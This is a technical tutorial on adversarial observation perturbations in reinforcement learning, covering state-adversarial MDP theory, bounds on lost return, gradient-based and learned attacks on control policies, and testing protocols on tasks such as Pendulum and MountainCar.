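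On tasks with many readings, this effect adds to the attacker's advantage within a single step. Zhang and colleagues limited both random and aimed errors to an L-infinity norm of 0.075 per step on normalised readings. Random errors lowered a PPO policy's return on Hopper from 3,168 to 2,915, and their strongest attack lowered it to 734. On Humanoid, the return was 5,271 without errors, 5,648 with random errors and 884 under the strongest attack. The apparent gain from random errors is well within the variation between episodes.

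### Where the linear picture fails

In the scalar system, doubling the error doubles the shift. A policy with discrete actions can't respond in proportion, because an error either changes the action or leaves it unchanged. The MountainCar policy that always pushes in the direction of motion switches actions at velocity zero, which is where every episode begins. The car starts at a position between −0.6 and −0.4, close enough to the valley floor that the engine is stronger than gravity. If an attacker reverses the sign of the velocity reading from the start, the speed never exceeds 0.002. The attacker can therefore hold the car in the valley for the whole episode with a velocity error just above 0.002, about 3% of the top speed. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.002 also causes some wrong pushes at the start, but the car soon moves too fast for such errors to change the sign of the reading.

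*Hysteresis-Based RL* (2022) describes a similar failure in a vehicle that has to avoid an obstacle. The policy steers left on one side of a dividing line in front of the obstacle and right on the other. If observation noise always makes the vehicle appear to be on the wrong side of the line, the policy keeps steering back to the line until the vehicle crashes. The paper presents two tasks in which policies trained with PPO and DQN are vulnerable near such lines, where arbitrarily small noise can cause the failure. A vehicle that starts well away from the line is safe from small errors, so the average return over many starting points can hide the problem.

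Limits on the action also make the lost return disproportionate to the observation error. Under the linear Pendulum policy, a constant error of 0.10 makes the rod lean 20 degrees, which lowers the return by only about 0.13 points per step. An error of 0.12 would require a torque of 2.05, just beyond the motor's limit, so the rod falls and hangs, which lowers the return by almost 10 points per step.

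A policy cannot recover from some mistakes, such as a fall in Hopper. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge, which is virtually impossible to cross if an attacker removes nearly all the information in the observation, however long the policy trains. The policy can still recover from the same corruption where many nearby states lead to similar futures. If another route is only slightly worse than the bridge when the observations are correct, a robust policy should take that route.

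### The state-adversarial decision process

A Markov decision process, the standard model of the control loop, consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′, which depend only on the current state s and action a. The SA-MDP of Zhang and colleagues adds an adversary that can replace the policy's reading of the true state s with any ŝ from a set B(s), such as the L-infinity box around s. The policy then draws its action from π(· | ŝ), but the environment still transitions from s.

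The adversary in this model has no memory and always gives the same false reading in the same state. The model cannot directly represent a per-episode budget, because what the adversary can do then depends on how much of the budget it has already used. Adding the remaining budget to the state solves this.

For a fixed policy, the adversary's task is itself an ordinary Markov decision process. Its states are the true states, its actions are the false readings, and its reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. With finitely many states and actions, such a process always has a deterministic solution that is best from every starting state, so a worst adversary exists. The value of the policy against it satisfies

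$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\bigr].$$

Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess for $\tilde V$ leads to the solution, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, had already described the attacker's problem this way. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) uses the same construction for an adversary that tries to maximise a separate safety cost. According to *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), a strongest adversary also exists when states are continuous and actions are finite.

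Finding the best policy is harder, because the worst adversary changes with the policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that a memoryless policy that is best from every starting state may not exist. Their example has three states in a circle and two actions, "stay" and "move". The printed list of transitions has small errors, but the following rules reproduce the published values. Moving out of state 1 earns a reward of 1, as does staying in state 2 or 3. Every other choice earns 0. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary can show the agent any state in place of the true one.

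| Policy | Worst-case value from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.98 | 52.4 | 77.9 | 67.7 |

With correct readings, the policy in the top row earns a point at every step, for a value of 100. The adversary reduces this to 0 by showing state 1 as state 2 and the other two states as state 1, which makes every action wrong. The other policies ignore the reading, so false readings can't affect them.

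To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, a policy has to stay when the reading is 2 or 3, and also when it is 1, because the adversary could show that reading in either state. But a policy that always stays earns nothing from state 1, where a coin toss earns 50, so no policy is best from all three states. Randomness can also help, because no deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin toss from every state. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy always matches or beats any random one. The policy in the last row, which is not in the paper, beats the coin toss from every state but still earns less than 100 from states 2 and 3.

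The difficulty comes from requiring one policy to be best from every state. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) instead averages the worst-case value over the possible starting states. It proves that, for finite states and actions, a policy maximising this average exists, even with several cooperating agents. If the three states in the example are equally likely at the start, always staying averages 66.7 and tossing the coin averages 50. But always staying gives up all return from state 1, which may be unacceptable if that state is the dangerous one.

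Gaussian noise poses a different problem because its distribution does not depend on the policy. The task becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the policy sees only noisy observations of the state. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) points out that the best policies for such processes typically need the history of observations, so giving the policy memory may help.

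### A bound on the lost return

If an error barely changes what the policy does, it should cost little. To make this precise, researchers compare the action probabilities for the true state with those for the false reading. The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_a\lvert P(a)-Q(a)\rvert ,$$

which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. If a quantity lies between −M and M, its average under P and its average under Q differ by at most $2M\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)$.

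Let α be the largest distance that any permitted error can cause in any state, R the largest absolute reward, and $\lVert V^\pi\rVert$ the largest absolute value of the policy with correct readings. Let D be the largest gap, over all states, between the nominal and perturbed values. Russo and Proutiere split this gap into three parts:

- The changed action alters the immediate reward by at most 2αR.
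- It also alters the probabilities of the next states, which changes the discounted future value by at most 2αγ‖V^π‖.
- The errors continue from the next state onward, which adds at most γD.

Thus D ≤ 2αR + 2αγ‖V^π‖ + γD, and solving for D gives their bound:

$$D\le\frac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,\bigl(R+\gamma\lVert V^\pi\rVert\bigr).$$

Since no value can exceed R/(1 − γ), the right-hand side is at most 2αR/(1 − γ)².

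Zhang and colleagues published a similar bound in 2020, with the constant 2R[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]. In September 2026, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the proof omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) in one term. Their corrected bound is

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}})\le\frac{2R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb E_{s\sim d^\pi}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi,\pi^{\mathrm{wc}})[s]\bigr],$$

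where J is the expected discounted return, $\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}$ is the policy under the worst adversary, and $d^\pi$ describes how often the unperturbed policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. The mean distance over these states replaces the maximum over all states. The constant has a simple explanation. At each visited state, replacing the nominal action with the perturbed one, while the attack continues afterwards, changes the value by at most 2R/(1 − γ) times the distance. The discounted visits have a total weight of 1/(1 − γ), which supplies the other factor.

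A small example shows that the original constant is too low. Suppose the right action earns 1 point and leaves the state unchanged, while the wrong one earns −1 and leads to a state that earns −1 at every step from then on. With γ = 0.5, a perturbation that makes the wrong action 1% likely lowers the value by 0.079. The original formula gives a maximum loss of 0.06, and the corrected one gives 0.08. At γ = 0.99 and R = 1, however, the two constants are 19,802 and 20,000, so the correction makes little practical difference.

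When every return lies between −100 and 100, the gap cannot exceed 200, so a bound with a constant of 20,000 is informative only if the mean distance is below 0.01. In general, the mean distance has to be below 1 − γ. For a DQN policy, the distance in any state is 1 if the error changes the chosen action and 0 if it does not, so the bound is informative only if the adversary changes the action in fewer than 1% of the discounted visits. If the bound uses the maximum distance instead of the mean, a single state in which the error changes the action makes it useless.

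The bound is nearly exact in the example above because a wrong action there is irreversible. Since the bound must hold in such environments, it is far too pessimistic where the effects of a mistake fade within a few steps.

### Deterministic continuous actions

Total variation distance has a further weakness when a policy outputs one exact torque, as DDPG does. If an error changes the torque from 1.00 to 1.01, the two distributions have no action in common, so the distance is 1, the same as for a change from 2 to −2. The bound therefore permits the largest possible loss for any change in torque.

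Zhang and colleagues avoid this by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the action. The distributions around two nearby torques then overlap, and the distance depends on how far apart the torques are. For actions separated by a Euclidean distance d, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}=2\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)-1\approx0.40\,\frac d\sigma ,$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the approximation holds for small d. Their paper gives 0.80 instead of 0.40, because the proof omits the factor of ½ in the definition of the distance. This makes their estimate too cautious but not unsafe.

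With σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the bound is informative only for torque changes below about 0.0125. An L-infinity error of 0.1 can change the linear Pendulum policy's torque by 1.1, which is far larger. Increasing σ reduces the total variation distance, but the bound then applies to a policy with noisier actions, which probably has a lower return even without observation errors. The calculation is useful in practice because it replaces total variation with the ordinary distance between actions, which training methods can penalise directly.

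### Smooth policies

The bounds suggest that a policy whose actions change gradually with its readings should be robust. Russo and Proutiere make this explicit. If the total variation distance between the action distributions for any two states is at most L times the distance between the states, then an error of size ε can cause a distance of at most Lε. Replacing α with Lε in their bound gives

$$D\le\frac{2L\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\,\bigl(R+\gamma\lVert V^\pi\rVert\bigr).$$

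The proof also covers random errors, with ε replaced by the average size of the error. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 in three readings has an average Euclidean length of 0.16, so its bound is the same as for an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.16. The bound does not account for the cancellation that makes random errors much less harmful in the scalar system.

The smoothness it requires can also be incompatible with the task. At γ = 0.99, R = 1 and ε = 0.05, L must be below 0.2. If MountainCar's velocity is scaled to run from −1 to 1, the action probabilities at full speed left and at full speed right can differ by at most 0.4, but a policy that reliably pushes in the direction of motion needs them to differ by close to 1.

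In Russo and Proutiere's experiments, a learned attacker with ε = 0.07 lowered performance by 30% on discrete MountainCar and by 13% on the continuous version. They attribute the difference to the smoother policies that DDPG learns for continuous actions. The comparison is only suggestive, because the discrete policies were trained with DQN and the two versions have different rewards.

The effect of smoothness is easy to isolate in the scalar system, where the policy multiplies its reading by a gain (0.15 above) and a lower gain makes the policy smoother.

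| Gain | Shift from a constant error e | Standard deviation from Gaussian noise of size e |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 6.0e | 0.43e |
| 0.15 | 1.5e | 0.34e |
| 0.30 | 1.2e | 0.45e |
| 1.05 | 1.05e | 1.05e |

Lowering the gain from 0.30 to 0.15 reduces the effect of random noise but increases the effect of a constant error. At 0.06, both effects are larger than at 0.15, because the policy barely overcomes the system's own growth, so errors fade slowly. At 0.05 or below, the policy cannot bring the state back to zero even with perfect readings. Limiting a network's sensitivity can therefore improve robustness only if the policy still reacts strongly enough to control the system.

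## How damaging perturbations are found

For the scalar system and the linear Pendulum policy, a few lines of algebra give the most harmful error. A trained network has thousands of weights and no such formula, so researchers use search programs called attacks to look for harmful errors in the observations of a policy, called the victim. They use attacks mainly to measure robustness. The return under any attack within the budget is an upper limit on the worst-case return, so a policy that withstands a weak attack may still fail under a stronger one with the same budget.

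### Random search

The simplest test adds random errors within the budget. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws each error uniformly between −ε and ε and clips the perturbed reading to its valid range. This test requires no knowledge of the victim and measures only the effect of unstructured noise.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a "naive" attack that searches for damaging noise by random sampling. At each step, the attack samples many noise values and computes the action the policy would take under each. It then keeps the noise whose action has the lowest Q-value in the true state.

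The success of random sampling depends on the number of readings. For the linear Pendulum policy and an L-infinity budget of 0.1, about one uniform draw in 70 raises the torque by at least 80% of the largest possible increase, so a hundred draws usually include one. For a linear policy with 17 equally weighted readings, only about one draw in 40 billion would reach that 80% threshold.

### One-step gradient attacks

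A gradient attack calculates the direction of the error instead of guessing it. Let L be a quantity the attacker tries to raise, such as the torque in the harmful direction, and let g be its gradient, which lists its slopes with respect to the readings. For a small error, L changes as it would for a linear policy with weights g, so the most harmful error under each norm can be found as before.

Under an L-infinity limit, each error goes to its limit, with the sign of its slope:

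$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g).$$

This is FGSM. Under an L2 limit, the best error points along the gradient and uses the full length:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}.$$

An attacker who can change at most k readings (an L0 limit), each by at most c, picks the k readings with the largest slopes and changes each by c in the direction of its slope. If the caps differ between readings, the attacker ranks the readings by slope times cap.

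Suppose Pendulum's rod is at rest and leans 0.1 radians from upright, so the correct observation is (0.995, 0.100, 0). The linear policy applies a torque of −0.79, which moves the rod back toward upright. The attacker tries to raise the torque, whose slopes with respect to the three observed values are (−1, −8, −2).

| Budget | Perturbation | Resulting torque |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | −0.79 |
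| L-infinity, 0.1 | (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | 0.31 |
| L2, 0.1 | (−0.012, −0.096, −0.024) | 0.04 |
| One reading, cap 0.1 | (0, −0.1, 0) | 0.01 |

All three attacks stop the motor from resisting gravity, so the rod moves further from upright.

Gradient-based attacks on a DQN policy need an extra step, because the chosen action stays constant between abrupt switches and so has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Pattanaik and colleagues convert the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function and use the gradient of those probabilities.

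Computing a gradient directly requires the network's weights. An attacker who can only query the policy can estimate the gradient by shifting each reading slightly up and down, as Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019) do in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*. This takes two queries per reading, or six for Pendulum, 34 for HalfCheetah and 56,448 for an Atari policy with 28,224 inputs. Xiao and colleagues also train a copy of the policy on its recorded outputs and compute the perturbations on the copy. Fan and colleagues search for perturbations without additional queries, using a surrogate policy and a model of the safety constraints. They train both on recorded demonstrations, which may come from a different controller.

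### Repeated steps and projection

In a neural network, the slopes change as the perturbation grows, so a single large step can go wrong. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step leaves the permitted set, a projection returns the perturbation to it:

$$\delta_{k+1}=\operatorname{Proj}\bigl(\delta_k+\eta\,v_k\bigr),$$

where η is the step size and $v_k$ is sign(g) for L-infinity or g/‖g‖₂ for L2. The projection depends on the norm:

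- For L-infinity, it clips every error to the range from −ε to ε.
- For L2, it multiplies the whole perturbation by ε/‖δ‖₂ if its length exceeds ε.
- For L0, it keeps the k largest errors, sets the others to zero, and applies the cap.

This example uses the same Pendulum observation, but the policy is now a neural network. At the current perturbation, the slopes of the torque are (2, −6, −3), a vector of Euclidean length 7. All budgets are 0.1, and the step size is 0.035. The L0 attacker may change one reading and steps along the normalised gradient.

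| Norm | Before the step | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (−0.01, −0.09, −0.02) | (0.025, −0.125, −0.055) | (0.025, −0.1, −0.055) |
| L2 | (−0.01, −0.09, −0.02) | (0, −0.12, −0.035) | (0, −0.096, −0.028) |
| L0 | (0, −0.09, 0) | (0.01, −0.12, −0.015) | (0, −0.1, 0) |

The L-infinity perturbation raises the cosine from 0.995 to 1.02, which no angle can produce. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) therefore also requires the perturbed observation to lie in the task's state domain. Clipping the cosine to 1 would bring it within range, but the cosine and sine would still not correspond to the same angle.

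Gradient attacks can fail where the policy's output is flat. If the rod leans 0.3 radians (17 degrees) at rest, the linear formula gives a torque of −2.32, which the motor limits to −2. A small error leaves the torque at −2, so the gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction. Yet subtracting 0.1 from every reading changes the torque to −1.22, which is too weak to hold the rod. The attacker can avoid this false impression of robustness by taking the gradient before the limit applies or by starting from several random perturbations.

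A simple way to check a PGD search is to run it for more steps. Zhang and colleagues increased the number of steps from 10 to 50 against their most robust Atari policies and found no further loss. This suggests the search had converged, but doesn't prove the search had found the worst perturbation.

Some attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the action instead of the worst one within a budget. *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu and Sun, 2022) describes the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises the size of the perturbation plus a multiple of the probability of the preferred action.

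### What the attacker tries to change

The choice of L matters as much as the search method. Huang and colleagues' attack lowers the probability of the policy's preferred action. In MountainCar, a policy that should push right might then coast, which does little harm, instead of pushing left. Pattanaik and colleagues raise the probability of the action with the lowest Q-value, which in this example is pushing left.

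For continuous actions, the maximal action difference (MAD) attack of Zhang and colleagues maximises the distance between the actions for the true and the perturbed state,

$$\bigl(\pi(s)-\pi(s+\delta)\bigr)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(\pi(s)-\pi(s+\delta)\bigr),$$

where π(s) is the mean action and Σ is the covariance of the policy's random actions. The distance has its minimum, zero, at δ = 0, and its gradient there is also zero. An attack that starts from the correct observation would therefore never move. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the gradient steps. Schott and colleagues, in their 2026 work on reward-preserving attacks, measure the distance from a random target within 0.00005 of the original action, which gives a nonzero gradient in a partly random direction.

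A large change in action does not always reduce the return. When Pendulum's rod hangs motionless, swinging it up to the left is as good as swinging it up to the right, so an error that reverses the torque from 2 to −2 causes the largest possible change in action without reducing the return. The change from −2 to −1.22 for the rod at 17 degrees is about a fifth as large, but it makes the rod start to fall. The bounds on lost return guarantee only that a small change in action causes a limited loss. On one Walker2d policy, Zhang and colleagues' MAD attack reduced the return from a nominal 4,620 to 4,469, while their value-based attack reduced it to 914.

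A value-based attack uses the critic, the Q-function that algorithms such as DDPG learn alongside the policy. It minimises

$$Q\bigl(s,\pi(s+\delta)\bigr),$$

the value in the true state of the action that the false reading triggers. Pattanaik and colleagues' version for DDPG also differentiates the critic with respect to its own state input, as if the perturbation changed the true state. Zhang and colleagues found that keeping this input fixed makes the attack more successful. Suppose an error makes Pendulum's rod appear to lean further than it does. The false state has a lower value, so the uncorrected attack may favour this error, although the policy responds by pushing the rod back harder.

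PPO has a similar problem because it learns only a state-value function V. Minimising V(s + δ) finds a perturbed observation with a low estimated value, but the policy may still choose a good action in response.

Pattanaik and colleagues guard against overshooting by trying several step lengths along the gradient and keeping the one whose resulting action has the lowest Q-value. In their tests on CartPole and MountainCar, this attack did the most damage, followed by random search, which outperformed the attack of Huang and colleagues. Random search may have done so well because observations have only four readings in CartPole and two in MountainCar. It also used Q-values to choose among perturbations, which the attack of Huang and colleagues does not.

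An attack on a critic is only as good as the critic. If training left the Q-function inaccurate or jagged, its gradient points in useless directions and a fragile policy appears robust. Robust Sarsa, also by Zhang and colleagues, avoids this by training a new Q-function for the finished policy. It records episodes and minimises

$$\sum_i\bigl[r_i+\gamma Q(s_i',a_i')-Q(s_i,a_i)\bigr]^2+\lambda\sum_i\max_{\hat a\in B(a_i)}\bigl[Q(s_i,\hat a)-Q(s_i,a_i)\bigr]^2 .$$

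The first sum trains each Q-value to match the reward plus the discounted value of the next state and action, as in Sarsa. The second, weighted by λ, penalises large changes in value between an action and its close neighbours in B, for example those within 0.05 when actions run from 0 to 1. The attack then follows the gradient of the new Q-function through the policy network, so it needs the policy's weights but not the original critic, and it also works on PPO.

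Even a perfect Q-function of this kind does not account for the attacker's later perturbations, because it gives the expected return if the policy receives correct observations from the next step onward.

### The attacker's decision process

Suppose a robot with correct readings takes a door that leads to 10 points. One false reading could send it through a second door, which leads to 7 points, or through a third, which leads to a narrow ledge. With correct readings on the ledge, the robot crosses it and earns 9 points, but a second false reading there makes it fall, for a return of −10. An attacker who minimises the ordinary Q-value prefers the second door, because that value assumes correct readings from then on and 7 is less than 9. An attacker who plans both false readings sends the robot to the ledge to make it fall.

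To plan both false readings, the attacker has to solve a Markov decision process in which the actions are the false readings and the reward is the negative of the victim's. The attacker can plan from the true state alone unless the victim has a memory, in which case the state of the attacker's process must also include the memory's contents.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* illustrates this with a small grid that contains a goal and some traps. The victim uses an exact table of actions instead of a neural network, and easily reaches the goal when its readings are correct. An attacker that can only shift the reported position to a neighbouring cell repeatedly makes the victim enter a trap. The weakness therefore lies in the policy itself, not in the irregularities of a network.

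On discrete MountainCar, an experimenter can solve the attacker's decision problem almost exactly. The true state is only two numbers, so a grid of 200 by 200 cells covers it finely. A false reading matters only through the action it triggers, so the experimenter first lists which of the three actions the permitted readings can produce in each cell. The experimenter then works backward from the 200th step, choosing the most harmful of those actions in every cell. This takes at most 24 million small calculations. The result is approximate only because the states and readings are placed on grids. The experimenter could use it to measure how close other attacks come to the true worst case.

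### Learned attackers

With more readings, such a grid becomes too large, and the attacker has to learn from experience. Russo and Proutiere use DDPG. Their attacker's network receives the true state and outputs a perturbation x. A fixed final layer replaces x with

$$\min\Bigl(1,\frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert x\rVert_2}\Bigr)\,x ,$$

so every output satisfies the L2 limit. DQN would need a separate output for every possible false reading, whereas DDPG can output a continuous perturbation.

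The basic version only has to observe states and rewards. An attacker who also sees the victim's actions can use the fact that, for a deterministic victim, the value of showing ŝ is exactly the negative of the value of the action π(ŝ) in the true state. The attacker's critic can then learn values for actions, which usually have fewer dimensions than readings. Passing the gradient from this critic back to the perturbation requires the victim's weights, which can also guide exploration. On MountainCar, occasionally mixing the random exploration noise with a gradient toward the victim's least likely action strengthened the attack, lowering the perturbed return from −163 to −174.

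Russo and Proutiere trained each attacker at ε = 0.05 and tested other budgets by changing only its final layer. An attacker trained separately for each budget might do more damage, so their results at other budgets are less reliable estimates of the worst case.

SA-RL, the attack in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, follows the same principle with PPO and an L-infinity limit. At each step, the attacker's network samples a perturbation, clips it to the budget and passes the result to the victim. The program stores the true state, the perturbation, the negative of the victim's reward and the next state, and PPO updates the attacker from batches of these records. SA-RL needs no weights or gradients from the victim, but it needs the true state at every step and enough access to run the victim for many episodes. On Ant and HalfCheetah, it made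 the robots run backward, whereas Robust Sarsa only brought them nearly to a halt.

Both methods must learn a perturbation for every reading. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), which has less to learn because it divides the attack between two components. A *director*, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses how the victim's action should change. An *actor*, an optimisation routine that needs no training, searches for the permitted reading that comes closest to producing that change.

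For continuous actions, the director names a target action $\hat a$, and the actor solves

$$\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\lVert\pi(\hat s)-\hat a\rVert .$$

For Pendulum, the director therefore outputs one torque instead of three errors. With the rod at 0.1 radians and an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the linear policy can produce torques from −1.89 to 0.31. If the director outputs 2, the actor perturbs the observation so that the policy produces 0.31. For a DQN policy, the director picks an action, and the actor tries to make the victim choose it. For a stochastic policy with discrete actions, the director picks a direction for shifting the action probabilities. Sun and colleagues prove that at least one optimal attack always shifts them as far as the budget allows, so the director doesn't need to learn how far to shift them.

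The reduction in dimension is largest for images, since an Atari policy has thousands of inputs but at most 18 actions. In Sun and colleagues' Atari tests, SA-RL did about as much damage as random noise, while PA-AD, trained for the same number of steps, brought the score down to the lowest possible value in several games. However, PA-AD requires the victim's weights, and the proof that it can find the strongest attack assumes that the director and actor both solve their problems exactly. SA-RL was stronger on HalfCheetah, where it reduced the victim's return to −660, compared with −356 for PA-AD.

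| Attack | Victim's weights | Value function | What it trains | Plans for later false readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | No | None | Nothing | No |
| Random search | No, only queries | Victim's critic | Nothing | No |
| FGSM or PGD on the action, including MAD | Yes | None | Nothing | No |
| Critic-based gradient | Yes | Victim's critic | Nothing | No |
| Robust Sarsa | Yes | Its own | A Q-function | No |
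| DDPG attacker of Russo and Proutiere | Optional | Its own | An attack policy and critic | Yes |
| SA-RL | No | Its own | An attack policy and value function | Yes |
| PA-AD | Yes | Depends on the training algorithm | A director | Yes |

A learned attacker can fail because its training went badly, which makes the victim look robust. The SA-RL experiments therefore used hundreds of attackers with different settings against a single policy, and the reported result was the lowest return. In September 2026, Andam and colleagues still trained Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD separately for each victim, which took considerable computation. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* likewise freezes the defended policy before training a DQN attacker against it.

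### Corrupting a few readings or a few steps

An L0 attacker has to choose which readings to corrupt and what false values to give them. There are 3 ways to choose one of Pendulum's readings, 680 ways to choose three of HalfCheetah's 17, and about 10³⁸ ways to choose ten of an Atari policy's inputs.

A greedy attack corrupts the single reading that does the most damage, keeps that change, and then looks for the next one. This is optimal for a linear policy but can fail when readings duplicate each other. Suppose a drone has three altimeters and its policy has learned to rely on roughly the middle value. Changing any one altimeter has little effect, so the greedy search chooses another sensor. It misses that changing two altimeters together would let the attacker control the apparent height.

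Selecting readings by their slopes is also unreliable when a reading may change over its whole range. For the upright pendulum, this method selects the sine of the angle, although a false velocity can change the linear formula's output more. Multiplying each slope by the permitted change corrects the ranking for this formula. But in a neural network, the slope at the correct reading is a poor guide to the effect of a value at the other end of the range.

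When a policy receives only two or three readings, the attacker can search a grid of possible values exhaustively. Testing 1,000 values for each of Pendulum's three readings takes 3,000 policy evaluations per step, and testing every combination for any two readings at once takes three million. This finds the worst false reading for a single step, up to the spacing of the grid, but planning over an episode still requires the attacker's decision process. The experimenter also has to specify whether the corrupted sensor may change during the episode. A fault usually stays in the same sensor, so testing for it requires a separate attacker for each reading.

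Reinforcement learning can also choose the perturbations. Russo and Proutiere described a frame of Pong by four numbers, two coordinates for the ball and one for each bat. At each step, their DQN attacker could shift one of these numbers by one pixel. The number of options was small enough for DQN to handle, and after 500 training episodes the victim's score was close to the lowest possible. The perturbed frames looked like ordinary Pong frames with one object slightly out of place.

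The number of ways to choose which time steps to attack grows just as quickly. An attacker who can perturb ten of Pendulum's 200 steps has about 2 × 10¹⁶ possible schedules, so most timed attacks use a rule to choose the steps. Kos and Song's rule, which is to attack when the value function is high, worked in Pong. It would waste the attacks in MountainCar, where a high value means the car is about to reach the flag and probably has enough speed to get there despite a wrong push.

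Yu and Sun describe two other ways to choose when to attack. Lin and colleagues attack when the policy assigns a much higher probability to its most likely action than to its least likely one. A large gap suggests that the choice of action matters, although the gap can also be large when the choice does not matter. Jianwen Sun and colleagues use a model to predict future states and estimate how much damage possible attacks would do there, which requires the model to be accurate.

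The attacker can learn when to attack together with what reading to show, without a special rule for timing. The experimenter adds the number of remaining attacks to the state of the attacker's decision process and lets the attacker leave a reading unchanged. The attacker can then save its attacks for moments when several in a row would cause a fall.

### Attacks that leave the task solvable

The strongest attack is the right one for measuring the worst case, but it can be a poor choice for training. If no policy could succeed under the attack, the learner receives no useful signal about how to improve. Earlier methods penalise large attacks or weaken the attacker when training becomes unstable, but these rules do not account for how dangerous each state is.

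In January 2026, Schott and colleagues proposed *reward-preserving attacks*, which adjust their strength to the current state. The definition compares three values, each for the best policy under the given conditions: $Q_{\text{clean}}$ without an attack, $Q_{\text{worst}}$ under the strongest permitted attack, and $Q_{\text{attack}}$ under the attack in question. The attack is α-reward-preserving if

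$$Q_{\text{attack}}(s,a)\ge Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\,\bigl[Q_{\text{clean}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\bigr]$$

for every state and action. If the clean value is 100, the worst-case value is 20 and α is 0.6, a policy adapted to the attack must still be able to earn 68. On the narrow bridge from their earlier example, this permits only weak perturbations, while on open ground the same α permits strong ones.

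The method chooses a perturbation's direction and size separately. A standard gradient attack supplies the direction. To limit the size η, the method tests 40 values, each three-quarters of the one before, and uses a learned critic's estimate of the return at each value to find the largest that satisfies the condition. It then draws the actual size from an exponential distribution with 99% of its probability below that limit. The mean is only about 22% of the limit, so most attacks are much weaker than the condition allows.

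The best policies under attack are unknown during training, so the critic evaluates a delayed copy of the learning policy instead. The guarantee in the definition therefore becomes an estimate, whose accuracy depends on the critic. Schott and colleagues first checked the mechanism on a fixed SAC policy for HalfCheetah, with an L2 limit of 0.3. Lowering α increased the average size of the perturbations and reduced the return, as intended.

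## How policies are tested and how much they lose

A policy's measured return under attack also depends on the units of the budget, the strength of the attack, the reward rule and the number of episodes. These factors sometimes change the return by more than the difference between two policies.

### A protocol for Pendulum and MountainCar

The units come first. If the tester subtracts the midpoint of each reading's range and divides by half its width, every reading in both tasks runs from −1 to 1. A scaled L-infinity budget then permits these physical errors:

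| Scaled budget | Pendulum, cosine and sine | Pendulum, velocity (rad/s) | MountainCar, position | MountainCar, velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.009 | 0.0007 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.027 | 0.0021 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.090 | 0.0070 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 2.40 | 0.270 | 0.0210 |

Many policies also scale their inputs using a running mean and standard deviation. The tester should freeze these statistics before the test, as Kresse and Lampert (2025) do for simulated robots in *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware*. Otherwise the mean gradually shifts toward the false readings, and subtracting it removes part of any constant offset, which makes the policy look more robust than it is.

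The budgets should range from one that causes no loss to one that causes complete failure, with extra points where the return drops. In MountainCar, a velocity error just above 0.002 is enough to keep the car in the valley when the policy always pushes in the direction of motion. That is a scaled budget of 0.03, so a grid starting at 0.1 would show only failure. The linear Pendulum policy lets the rod fall when every reading has a constant scaled error of about 0.05, so its test needs points between 0.03 and 0.1.

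Each noise model needs its own set of test levels. One option is to bound L-infinity noise by ε and L2 noise by ε√d, where d is the number of readings in an observation, and to give Gaussian noise a standard deviation of ε. For L0, one reading at a time is corrupted over its full range. This matching favours the L2 attacker, as in the Atari comparison by Huang and colleagues, because the L2 bound allows every perturbation that the L-infinity bound allows, and more. A lower return under L2 therefore doesn't show that L2 errors are more dangerous.

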